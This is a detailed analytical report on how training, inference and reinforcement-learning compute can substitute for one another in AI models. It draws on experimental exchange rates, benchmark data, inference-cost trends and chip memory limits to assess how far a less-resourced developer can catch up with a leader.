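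The exchange rate between training and search can also change as models improve. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment, one order of magnitude more training compute replaced about 1.6 orders of magnitude of search compute among weak players. Near perfect play, it took 1.6 orders of training to replace 1.1 orders of search, because larger networks could not reach perfect play on their own. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared. Their figure for weak players is higher than Jones's 1.2, probably in part because they used a fixed recipe for scaling up the networks, while he compared the best combinations of any kind.

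### When answers are cheap to check

Repeated sampling can replace far more training compute when every attempt can be checked easily and failed attempts do no harm. Villalobos and Atkinson studied this using results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its attempts at a problem, extra inference compute could replace at most one order of magnitude of training compute, and this took about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference. When it could submit every attempt, the fitted curves suggested that five or six orders of magnitude more inference could replace three or four orders of training.

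Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in the larger range because it extends the fit over twice the range of the data. On a set of mathematics problems, further attempts eventually stopped helping, even when every attempt counted. Still, repeated sampling has achieved large gains on practical tasks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open DeepSeek model try to fix real software faults from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It solved 15.9 percent of them in one attempt and 56 percent in 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. On several tasks, the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude.

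These results depend on the verifier. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program in 20 percent of its attempts and a faulty program that passes the tests in another 5 percent. If it keeps trying until a program passes, that program is correct 20/25 = 80 percent of the time. More attempts cannot raise that figure, so the model will never match one that is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt.

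*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that this happens with real models. The study generated at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and ran the ones that passed the benchmark's tests against a much more thorough set. Weaker models' passing solutions were more often faulty, and even with unlimited compute, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When faulty solutions were also penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The widest range is therefore most credible for tasks such as formal proofs, where a program can check an answer with certainty. For software, its credibility depends on how good the tests are.

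### The split that minimizes total compute

Exchange rates also determine how a developer should divide its chips. Let *T* be the compute used to train a model and *I* the compute used for all its inference, and suppose that β orders of magnitude of training can replace α orders of inference. Multiplying *T* by 10 to the power β*t* and dividing *I* by 10 to the power α*t* then leaves capability unchanged for any small *t*. The total becomes

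*T* × 10^(β*t*) + *I* × 10^(−α*t*).

If the original split minimized this total, the total's derivative at *t* = 0 is zero. That gives β*T* = α*I*, so training's share of the total, *T*/(*T* + *I*), is α/(α + β). Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same formula.

With β = 1 and α = 1.5, training should get 60 percent of compute. A developer who splits 100 units evenly can raise training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cut inference compute by 0.15 without changing capability, which lowers the total to 98.3 units. From a 60/40 split, the same change raises the total to 103.9 units, and the opposite change raises it to 104.2.

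The table applies the formula to the estimates from Villalobos and Atkinson.

| Technique | Training, in orders of magnitude (β) | Inference, in orders of magnitude (α) | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning, largest image models | 0.7 | 1 | 59% |
| Search in Hex, weak play | 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Search in Hex, near-perfect play | 1.6 | 1.1 | 41% |
| Repeated sampling, costly checks | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
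| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 3 | 6 | 67% |

The shares are rough, because the formula needs the slope at the developer's actual position and the table uses averages over the whole corner. But they all lie between about a third and two thirds. One stage should get ten times the compute of the other only if α is ten times β or a tenth of it, and none of the estimates is close to that. The formula is more likely to fail because a developer has reached an arm of the L, where extra compute in one stage can no longer replace compute in the other.

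Actual spending is close to the formula's result, but the match is weaker than it looks because most R&D compute does not go to the final training of released models. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, R&D is 60 percent of compute spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Training was about 62 percent of that total, and the share rises to 69 percent if another $1 billion for research is counted with training.

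### A joint law for pretraining and repeated attempts

The formula does not determine what kind of model to train, and that choice affects the cost of every later attempt. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* addresses it by adding repeated sampling to the standard law for pretraining. The standard law predicts a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. The joint law adds a term for the number of attempts *k*:

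loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *G*/*k*^γ.

*E* is the error that remains however large the other quantities become, and the rest of the letters are constants fitted to data (α and β here are unrelated to the exchange rates above). With several attempts, the loss is the negative logarithm of pass@k, so it falls as the chance of at least one correct answer rises.

The developer has separate budgets for training, which takes 6*ND* FLOP, and inference, which takes 2*Nk* FLOP per token of output. Halving *N* therefore allows twice as much training data (*D*) and twice as many attempts (*k*). This worsens predicted performance through the *N* term but improves it through the *D* and *k* terms, whereas in the standard law only the *D* term improves it. This is why the joint law favors small models trained on a lot of data.

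The researchers also tried predicting pass@k directly. Models with the same average accuracy (pass@1) can differ widely in pass@k, so the researchers modeled how the chance of success varies from problem to problem. This version favored even smaller models.

They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using eight simple tasks such as completing the last word of a passage, recalling a fact and doing short arithmetic. In the last-word task, with both budgets fixed, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and a pass@k of 49.9 percent. The model that followed the standard rule had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3 percent. Under the 6-and-2 rules, these budgets allowed about 115 billion training tokens and 27 attempts for the small model, and about 9 billion tokens and two attempts for the larger one. The overtrained models did better on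 all eight tasks and stayed ahead after fine-tuning on the three that had training sets, although the best size then shifted back slightly toward larger models.

The test assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute. The researchers calculated pass@k from the probability that each model gave to the known correct answer, so no verifier had to pick that answer out of 27 candidates. If the task is to supply a missing word or a fact, a verifier that could pick out the right answer could supply it without the model. The result applies to work such as proofs and well-tested code, where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

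Counting 2 FLOP per parameter also underestimates how much chip time small models need. To write each new token, a model has to read stored data about all the earlier ones, and the FLOP count leaves out the time this takes. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included it in estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 gigabytes to store the data for 32,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only about 2.3 times as much memory for the same data, or 8 gigabytes.

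On competition mathematics, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that extra inference compute was better used to run a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only beyond that size for longer reasoning or more attempts. For another family of models, the threshold was 7 billion. These thresholds depend on the model's design and could fall if each new token attended to only part of the earlier text, a change the same researchers found very effective. Their experiments used models that were already trained, so they do not contradict the case for training on more data, but they suggest that the best model for repeated attempts is larger than the joint law predicts.

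### A follower with few users

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, and both use 60 percent for training. At an exchange rate of 1.5, the follower can offset its tenfold training disadvantage by using 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much inference compute per answer as the leader. But its total inference compute is also ten times smaller, so it can answer only about 1/316 as many questions. At a rate of 1, it can answer 1/100 as many.

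Epoch AI uses the same arithmetic to model the leader's advantage. In its model, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is inference compute, *T* is training compute, and *c* is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that one order of magnitude of training compute replaces. A leader with ten times the compute in both stages gets 10^(1 + *c*) times the output. If *c* is 1.5, it can answer 316 times as many questions equally well. The compute ratio therefore understates the leader's advantage in how much work it can do, but can overstate its advantage on any one question.

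A follower with few users might therefore match the leader's public product with a tenth of the compute. Matching it with a hundredth would be much harder, because the training gap would be two orders of magnitude and most single techniques make up for about one. The follower would also do worse on difficult questions. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, extra inference compute brought only small gains on problems that the base model could rarely solve.

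The leader can also use more compute on selected questions. Villalobos and Atkinson expect companies with many users to keep inference cheap in their public products and run more capable, more expensive versions for themselves or a few customers. If the leader and the follower both concentrate on the same few research problems, the leader again has ten times the inference compute for each problem, as well as the better-trained model.

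A follower's choice of which model to train should depend more on how many tokens it will generate than on how many users it has. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* finds that the Chinchilla size is close to optimal when a model will generate far fewer tokens than it was trained on. But a follower that plans a thousand attempts at each question may generate as many tokens as a company with a thousand times the traffic, and then a smaller model trained for longer is the better choice.

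Two followers with available accounts use little of their compute for inference. Epoch AI's figures imply that R&D accounted for 79 percent of compute spending at the Chinese company MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, and 95 percent at its competitor Z.ai in the first half of the year. If extra inference always improved results at the rate of 1.5, both companies should have shifted compute from R&D to inference to give their few users better answers. Perhaps more inference no longer helped, or most of their R&D was for future models. The accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

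### The distance to frontier models

All these experiments used far less compute than training a frontier model does. The largest Hex runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the largest training budget behind the joint law was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The law's published forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times that budget. Small overtrained models may keep their advantage at that scale, but nobody has checked the recommended model sizes there, and a small error in a fitted exponent can change those sizes greatly. A frontier developer may also run short of good text, a limit that does not apply to an agent that learns from games against itself.

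Another weakness of the estimates from language models is their age. Villalobos and Atkinson worked with models from before reasoning training and judged that the models of 2023 used close to the least inference compute possible, so adding more was easy. Today's reasoning models already write long traces before they answer, which uses up part of the range that was available in 2023. Finding out how much remains requires measurements on current models.

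Finally, these studies all treat training as a single quantity. Jones's agents learned only by reinforcement learning (RL), and the models behind the joint law were pretrained, with at most some fine-tuning. None of the experiments varied pretraining and RL separately while also varying inference, so they cannot show whether extra inference offsets a leader's advantage in RL compute as easily as an equal advantage in pretraining compute.

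## Evidence from released models on what extra reasoning tokens buy

Public benchmark runs of released models often record how many tokens a model wrote as well as its score. Analysts can use these records to estimate how many extra tokens make up for less training compute in reasoning models trained on far more compute than the models used in experiments. However, analysts cannot vary model size, data and training methods one at a time, because developers have already chosen them.

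### Sorting models by training compute and tokens

Ruiloba Portilla studied whether developers could get around a legal limit on training compute by using more inference. He took scores and token counts from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. His main analysis covered GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents.

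For each benchmark, he sorted the runs into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and then into eight bands by number of tokens. He averaged the ten highest scores in each cell and joined the averages into one curve for each level of training compute. On GPQA Diamond, he read off the number of tokens at which each curve reached 70 percent. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, compared with 111,300 for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP.

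Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude and notes that it agrees with the rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. The width of the bands adds uncertainty. If the two curves are for the bands that start at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the models' training compute could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the exchange rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 orders of magnitude of tokens for each order of magnitude of training compute.

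A larger model also uses more FLOP per token, so a ratio of tokens is not a ratio of compute. If developers split extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, ten times the compute gives about 3.2 times the parameters. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.6 times as many FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla lists the use of tokens in place of compute as a limitation. With an even split, it changes the result by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, which is more than the difference between 1.4 and 1.16.

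### What else differs between the groups

Averaging the ten best runs tends to raise the scores of cells with more runs. Suppose the scores in every cell have the same average and a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-ten average would then be about 17 points higher in a cell with a hundred runs than in a cell with only ten, where it includes every run. Part of the gap between two curves may therefore reflect how many models people released and tested at each size.

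Release dates are a more serious problem. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, but Ruiloba Portilla had too few public runs to sort them by training compute, tokens and date together. The effect of date can be large. Denain, writing for Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens at high reasoning effort. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. That is a drop of 0.93 orders of magnitude in eight months, nearly as large as the 1.16 estimated in the GPQA comparison for ten times the training compute. If the larger models in that comparison were several months newer than the smaller ones, their age could explain much of the gap. If they were older, replacing training compute with inference takes more tokens than estimated.

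Developers also train their models differently. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the token counts cover one pass through the test, the smaller models wrote about 8,100 tokens per question and the larger ones about 560. Answers of 560 tokens are short for a reasoning model, so the comparison may be between small models with reasoning training and larger ones with little or none. In that case, some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens would come from reinforcement learning. A small model may also have learned from the outputs of a much larger one, whose training compute is not counted in the small model's total. Developers rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, so the sorting into bands also relies on estimates.

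An exchange rate of roughly one is plausible, but the 70 percent line on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence for anything more precise. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP also needed about one order of magnitude more tokens than models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This agrees with the GPQA result, but the same problems affect both.

### Two models released on the same day

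Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, the two OpenAI models in the earlier SciCode results, avoids many of these problems because they share a developer and a release date. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train but activates only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so token counts are a reasonable substitute for inference compute. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token count.

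For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla used the scores of two models, each at low and high reasoning effort. The gain from training compute is the difference between the two models at the same effort, and the gain from tokens is the difference between low and high effort for the same model. Dividing the gain per order of magnitude of training compute by the gain per order of magnitude of tokens gives an exchange rate.

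The exchange rate depends on which model's gain from extra tokens is used to calculate it. On SciCode, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens, so the rate based on the smaller model's gain is 5.15 times the rate based on the larger model's. A follower that tries to make up for a weaker model with longer reasoning is in the smaller model's position, so the higher rate applies, and averaging over both models would make catching up look too easy.

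The larger model tended to have this advantage on harder benchmarks, which fits the results of Snell and colleagues. However, the order did not exactly match Epoch AI's difficulty ratings. Each gpt-oss slope is based on only two points, so a small error in either score can change it considerably.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

For models released in each half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores on all four benchmarks in the main analysis rose with the number of tokens and then leveled off. In most half-years, the run with the most tokens did not score highest. Newer models scored higher at each number of tokens and usually kept improving up to higher token counts, except on the long-document test. But the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens did not consistently rise or fall over time.

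If the plateaus reflect a real limit, extra tokens cannot close a large gap in training compute. Even if 1.16 orders of magnitude more tokens offset each order of magnitude less training compute, a model trained with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need about 3,000 times as many tokens per answer, and its scores would probably level off long before that.

However, each curve joins different models rather than following one model as it uses more reasoning tokens. Some runs with very high token counts come from wordy models that are not especially capable, which could flatten the curve even if each model would have improved with more tokens. Scores also level off when a benchmark has few solvable questions left. And the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, which kept raising the share of problems solved in Brown and colleagues' experiments. The plateaus are therefore evidence about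 single long answers on tests with checkable results, mostly in science and mathematics.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

In the FrontierMath example, token use fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI later measured the trend more broadly, as Roodman and Bye report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). The group tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, that cost fell by 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

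The cost falls fastest, by 75-fold per year, soon after a model first reaches a given score. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. If so, part of the early decline reflects lower profit margins, not a reduction in the compute needed. Denain, writing for Epoch AI, lists several causes for the rest: chips give more computation for the money, software runs models more efficiently, smaller models learn to match older large ones, and developers train models to reason more concisely.

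Estimates of this decline vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Ruiloba Portilla calculated how fast the cost of running Artificial Analysis's combined index fell for models above various scores, and found a median of 73-fold per year. Weighting the estimates by their precision gave 32,000-fold, but this dropped to 27-fold when he left out one score threshold, where OpenAI's very expensive o1 had distorted the trend.

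The lowest figure comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores. At a given level of capability, the price per token fell by only about 40 percent per year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last seven months of that period. Zhu found no clear evidence that the cost per completed task fell. But he had to apply token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months, and his task data included only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so he does not treat this as a test of the 13-fold estimate. His index averages over the models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest one that is good enough. Epoch AI's measure is closer to what a follower would have to pay, because a follower can choose that cheapest model.

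### What cheaper inference does for followers

The leader usually offers a new capability when it is most expensive to run. A follower needs less inference compute for the same work if it can use the same improvements made since then. If costs fall 13-fold per year, they fall about 2.4-fold in four months, the average lag of open-weight models behind the leaders. They fall 4.2-fold in four months at the faster rate that Epoch AI found for new capabilities. At that faster rate, a follower with a quarter of the leader's inference budget could do about as much work at the leader's old level as the leader could four months earlier.

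Ordinary hardware can also soon be enough to match the best models' earlier performance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

The leader's costs fall too, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that made o3's score so cheap, comes from the same company as o3. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, partly because those companies also keep making each level of performance cheaper. If costs fall by the same proportion for both sides, the ratio between them stays the same. Falling costs therefore help a follower most when it needs to reach a fixed level, such as the ability to find a certain kind of software flaw, and much less when it has to keep up with a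 leader that is still improving.

### Longer thinking or more tasks

A developer with ten times a competitor's inference compute can generate ten times as many tokens per task or run ten times as many tasks. Ordinary capability comparisons measure only the effect of more tokens per task. Two developers running the same model at the same reasoning effort get the same benchmark score, even if one runs a thousand times as many copies.

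The number of tasks still matters when a company serves customers, searches many programs for security flaws or runs many research experiments. That number depends strongly on which model is used. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. The same chips could run fewer agents if the models were more capable.

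Once longer reasoning stops raising scores, developers can use further inference compute only to run more tasks or make separate attempts at the same task. Extra attempts raise capability on a task if a verifier can recognize a correct solution. A developer can also save good reasoning traces and train its next model on them, so a developer that can run more tasks than others today may have a more capable model later. Ruiloba Portilla considers this training on traces a greater threat to limits on training compute than longer reasoning. He finds that models are getting smaller relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, by a factor of about 0.58 per year. Smaller models need less compute to produce traces, but a company would also make its models smaller to reduce the cost of serving users. Public data do not show how much developers train on their own models'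 traces.

Even with the same model and chips, a developer has to trade speed for each user against total output. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five requests at a time, each user received 161 tokens per second and the system generated 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, each user received 32 tokens per second, but the total rose to about 48,900. A reasoning trace of 100,000 tokens would take about 10 minutes at the higher speed and 52 minutes at the lower one. A researcher waiting for one difficult answer would therefore want the system to handle few requests at a time, while a company processing a large backlog would want it to handle many.

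### Why memory limits text generation

The total rises so much because chips spend much of their time moving data when they generate text. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory, along with stored data about the earlier text. If the chips serve many users together, they can read the parameters once to generate a token for each user.

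Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, while moving the data takes 869 milliseconds for the whole group plus 0.5 per user. The two can happen at the same time, so the slower one determines the total time. The table gives the results before allowing for practical losses.

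| Users served together | Arithmetic | Moving data | Share of arithmetic capacity in use | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 ms | 870 ms | 0.2% | 1,150 |
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 16% | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 100% | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 100% | 667,000 |

With 100 users, only memory bandwidth (the rate at which the rack reads and writes data) limits output, so doubling it would nearly double output. With 2,000 users, the only limit is arithmetic speed. Doubling that would raise output by about 60 percent, at which point moving data would become the limit. When Epoch AI compared its model with measurements on real systems, it estimated that chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their rated bandwidth. Bandwidth therefore remains the limit up to a larger number of users than the table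 suggests.

The length of the text also affects how many tokens chips can generate. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second if every prompt had 8,000 tokens. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of agents working on large projects, they could generate only 500 million per second, a 40-fold drop with no change in the chips or their rated FLOP per second.

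### Counting chips by the agents they can run

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by the work they do, using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports that, on this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of the older H100 for running agents, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales data and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

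Replacing FLOP with memory bandwidth would not solve the problem either. The GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200, but 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the GB300 generates up to 2.83 times as many tokens per chip at the same speed for each user, because its larger memory allowed a more efficient way of dividing the work between chips. One chip's advantage over another therefore depends on the model, the length of the text and the speed that users expect.

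Differences between chips can greatly change how many more agents a leader can run than a follower. If a leader has ten times the follower's FLOP per second, but uses GB300 chips while the follower uses H100s, the leader can run about 100 times as many agents. If the follower's chips instead have unusually good memory for their arithmetic speed, the leader may be able to run less than ten times as many. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Estimating how many agents each country could run would also require knowing which chips make up those shares.

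Reinforcement learning is also slowed by generation, because the model writes its rollouts one token at a time. It can process the finished rollouts in parallel when it checks them and updates itself, as in pretraining. On Epoch AI's figures for the GB200 rack, reading a token in parallel takes about 0.125 microseconds. Writing one takes roughly the same number of FLOP, but about seven times as long when 2,048 rollouts run together. Once all but the 20 longest rollouts have finished, writing a token takes about 350 times as long as reading one. Two developers with equal FLOP per second can therefore complete very different numbers of rollouts, and a new chip with better memory can speed up reinforcement learning much more than pretraining.

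## Evidence from laboratories' charts on the returns to reinforcement learning

AI companies rarely publish charts of how a model's performance changes with RL compute, but OpenAI did so for o1 and o3, its first two generations of reasoning models. In October 2025, Ord used those charts to estimate that it takes a 100-fold increase in RL compute to match the gain from a 10-fold increase in inference compute, and about a 1,000-fold increase to match the gain from a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. The inference estimate is fairly well supported for the models he studied, but the pretraining estimate has much weaker support.

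### The two charts for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, includes two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and the points in each chart lie close to a straight line.

The compute axes in the announcement have no numbers. OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers, which Ord says confirms that each chart covers a factor of about 100 in compute. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 percentage points per order of magnitude. More RL raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points per order of magnitude. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. On that basis, matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000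 (100²) times more RL, and matching the gain from about three times more inference takes ten times more RL.

The rounding matters over a range this long. Dividing 30 by 16.5 gives 1.8, and at that rate the 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times as much RL, rather than 10,000 times.

Ord finds about the same inference slope as o1's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of visual puzzles. In each case, accuracy rises from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times more inference compute. He acknowledges that on some other benchmarks accuracy rises more slowly or levels off below 80 percent.

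His estimate also covers only longer reasoning. OpenAI reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with one answer each, 83 percent with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93 percent when a scoring model picked from 1,000. A thousandfold increase in inference compute added 19 points, or about 6 per order of magnitude. Scores rise more slowly as they approach 100 percent, but even with an S-curve fitted to allow for this, repeated sampling helped about a third as much per order of magnitude as longer reasoning did. By that measure, a tenfold increase in RL compute helped more than a tenfold increase in sampling.

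### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's launch video for o3 showed a longer training curve, with versions of o1 covering three orders of magnitude of compute and o3 a fourth. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent. Epoch AI infers that the axis shows RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis included pretraining, that version would have been barely pretrained and could hardly have solved about a quarter of the problems, as it did.

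The table compares both training curves with the inference slope from the o1 charts. The last column assumes that accuracy follows an S-curve instead of a straight line.

| Training curve | Increase in RL compute | Accuracy | Orders of RL per order of inference, straight line | Orders of RL per order of inference, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

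The results are all close to two, although both curves include o1 and come from the same company and the same kind of test.

The training curves may also make RL look more effective than it is. OpenAI (2025) states that it increased both training compute and reasoning at inference by an order of magnitude for o3. If models further along the curve also wrote longer reasoning traces, some of the rise in accuracy came from the additional inference compute.

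Comparing models at equal inference avoids this problem. Ord finds that o3 matched o1's performance with about a third of the inference, which is what his rate predicts for ten times more RL compute. However, OpenAI labels its charts of the two models as cost against performance, so a change in cost per token would also move the curves apart. Any improvement in OpenAI's methods or base model between o1 and o3 would also make the extra RL compute look more valuable than it was.

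GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. Ord notes that this would fit a further tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute GPT-5 used, so we cannot use the comparison to test the rate. Ord also points out that other leading companies' models perform about as well as OpenAI's. This is not strong evidence for the rate either, because a company could reach the same performance with a steeper curve and less compute, or a flatter curve and more.

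### From inference to pretraining

To include pretraining, Ord uses a rate from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, in which 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute matches one order of magnitude more training compute. A hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step between successive numbered GPT models up to GPT-4, then matches a thousandfold increase in inference. Matching it with RL would take the square of that, a millionfold increase. At these rates, ten times more RL helps as much as about 2.2 times more pretraining.

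A millionfold increase in compute over the largest training runs of 2025 is not feasible. Ord calculates that xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, would have to replace every chip with five new data centers of 200,000 chips each.

The rate of 1.5 is the weakest part of the argument. Jones's Hex experiment compared RL compute with inference compute, not pretraining compute, and found that one order of magnitude of RL replaced 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference. For o1, it replaced about half an order of magnitude. The rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson is not based on long reasoning traces, which the o1 chart measures.

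Small changes in the rates have large effects because the rates multiply in the exponent. With rates of 1.2 for training against inference and 1.8 for inference against RL, the millionfold increase becomes about 21,000-fold. Ruiloba Portilla's data on released models are consistent with rates from 0.8 to 2.3 for training against inference. Combined with Ord's factor of two, those rates give increases from 1,600-fold to 1.6 billion-fold. All of these figures imply that an order of magnitude of RL is worth less than one of pretraining, but they leave the size of the difference very uncertain.

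### Why scaling RL was cheap at first

Even with poor returns, RL was worth scaling up for the first developers to do so, because it started as a small share of total compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total by about 9 percent, from 101 to 110. At Ord's rate, this helps as much as tripling the tokens in every answer, which would triple the cost of serving users. Once RL also takes 100 units, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 200 to 1,100.

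The table compares this with increasing pretraining compute 2.2 times without increasing RL compute, which gives the same gain at Ord's rate.

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after ten times more RL | Total after an equally useful increase in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 1.6 times |

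For the same gain, RL needs far less compute than pretraining in the first row, slightly less in the second and much more in the third. If three orders of magnitude of RL compute are worth one of pretraining, the best split of a fixed total is one unit of RL for every three of pretraining. Poor returns per order of magnitude therefore don't justify keeping RL tiny. If two orders of magnitude of RL were worth one of pretraining, RL's best share of training compute would rise from a quarter to a third.

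Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling their total training costs. He thought that a further 10- or 100-fold increase might bring another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that cheap scaling would then end. Epoch AI had reached a similar view of the timing from the growth rate of RL compute. OpenAI released o3, which used ten times o1's RL compute, four months after o1. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. It could then grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months.

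### Information per unit of compute

Ord also gives a theoretical reason to expect little from RL in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a model that already knows a lot about language can predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token offers about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

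In RL with a pass-or-fail verifier, a whole attempt gives at most one bit of information, and only on tasks where the model succeeds half the time. At a 10 percent success rate, it gives about 0.47 bits on average. At one bit, a 10,000-token attempt gives 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. If an agent writes a million tokens to complete a long task, it gives three million times less.

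These limits on what a model could learn do not measure what it actually learns. Ord notes that a verifier can give partial credit, and that much of the information in pretraining text has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. By contrast, it is nearly always worth knowing whether an attempt at a useful task succeeded.

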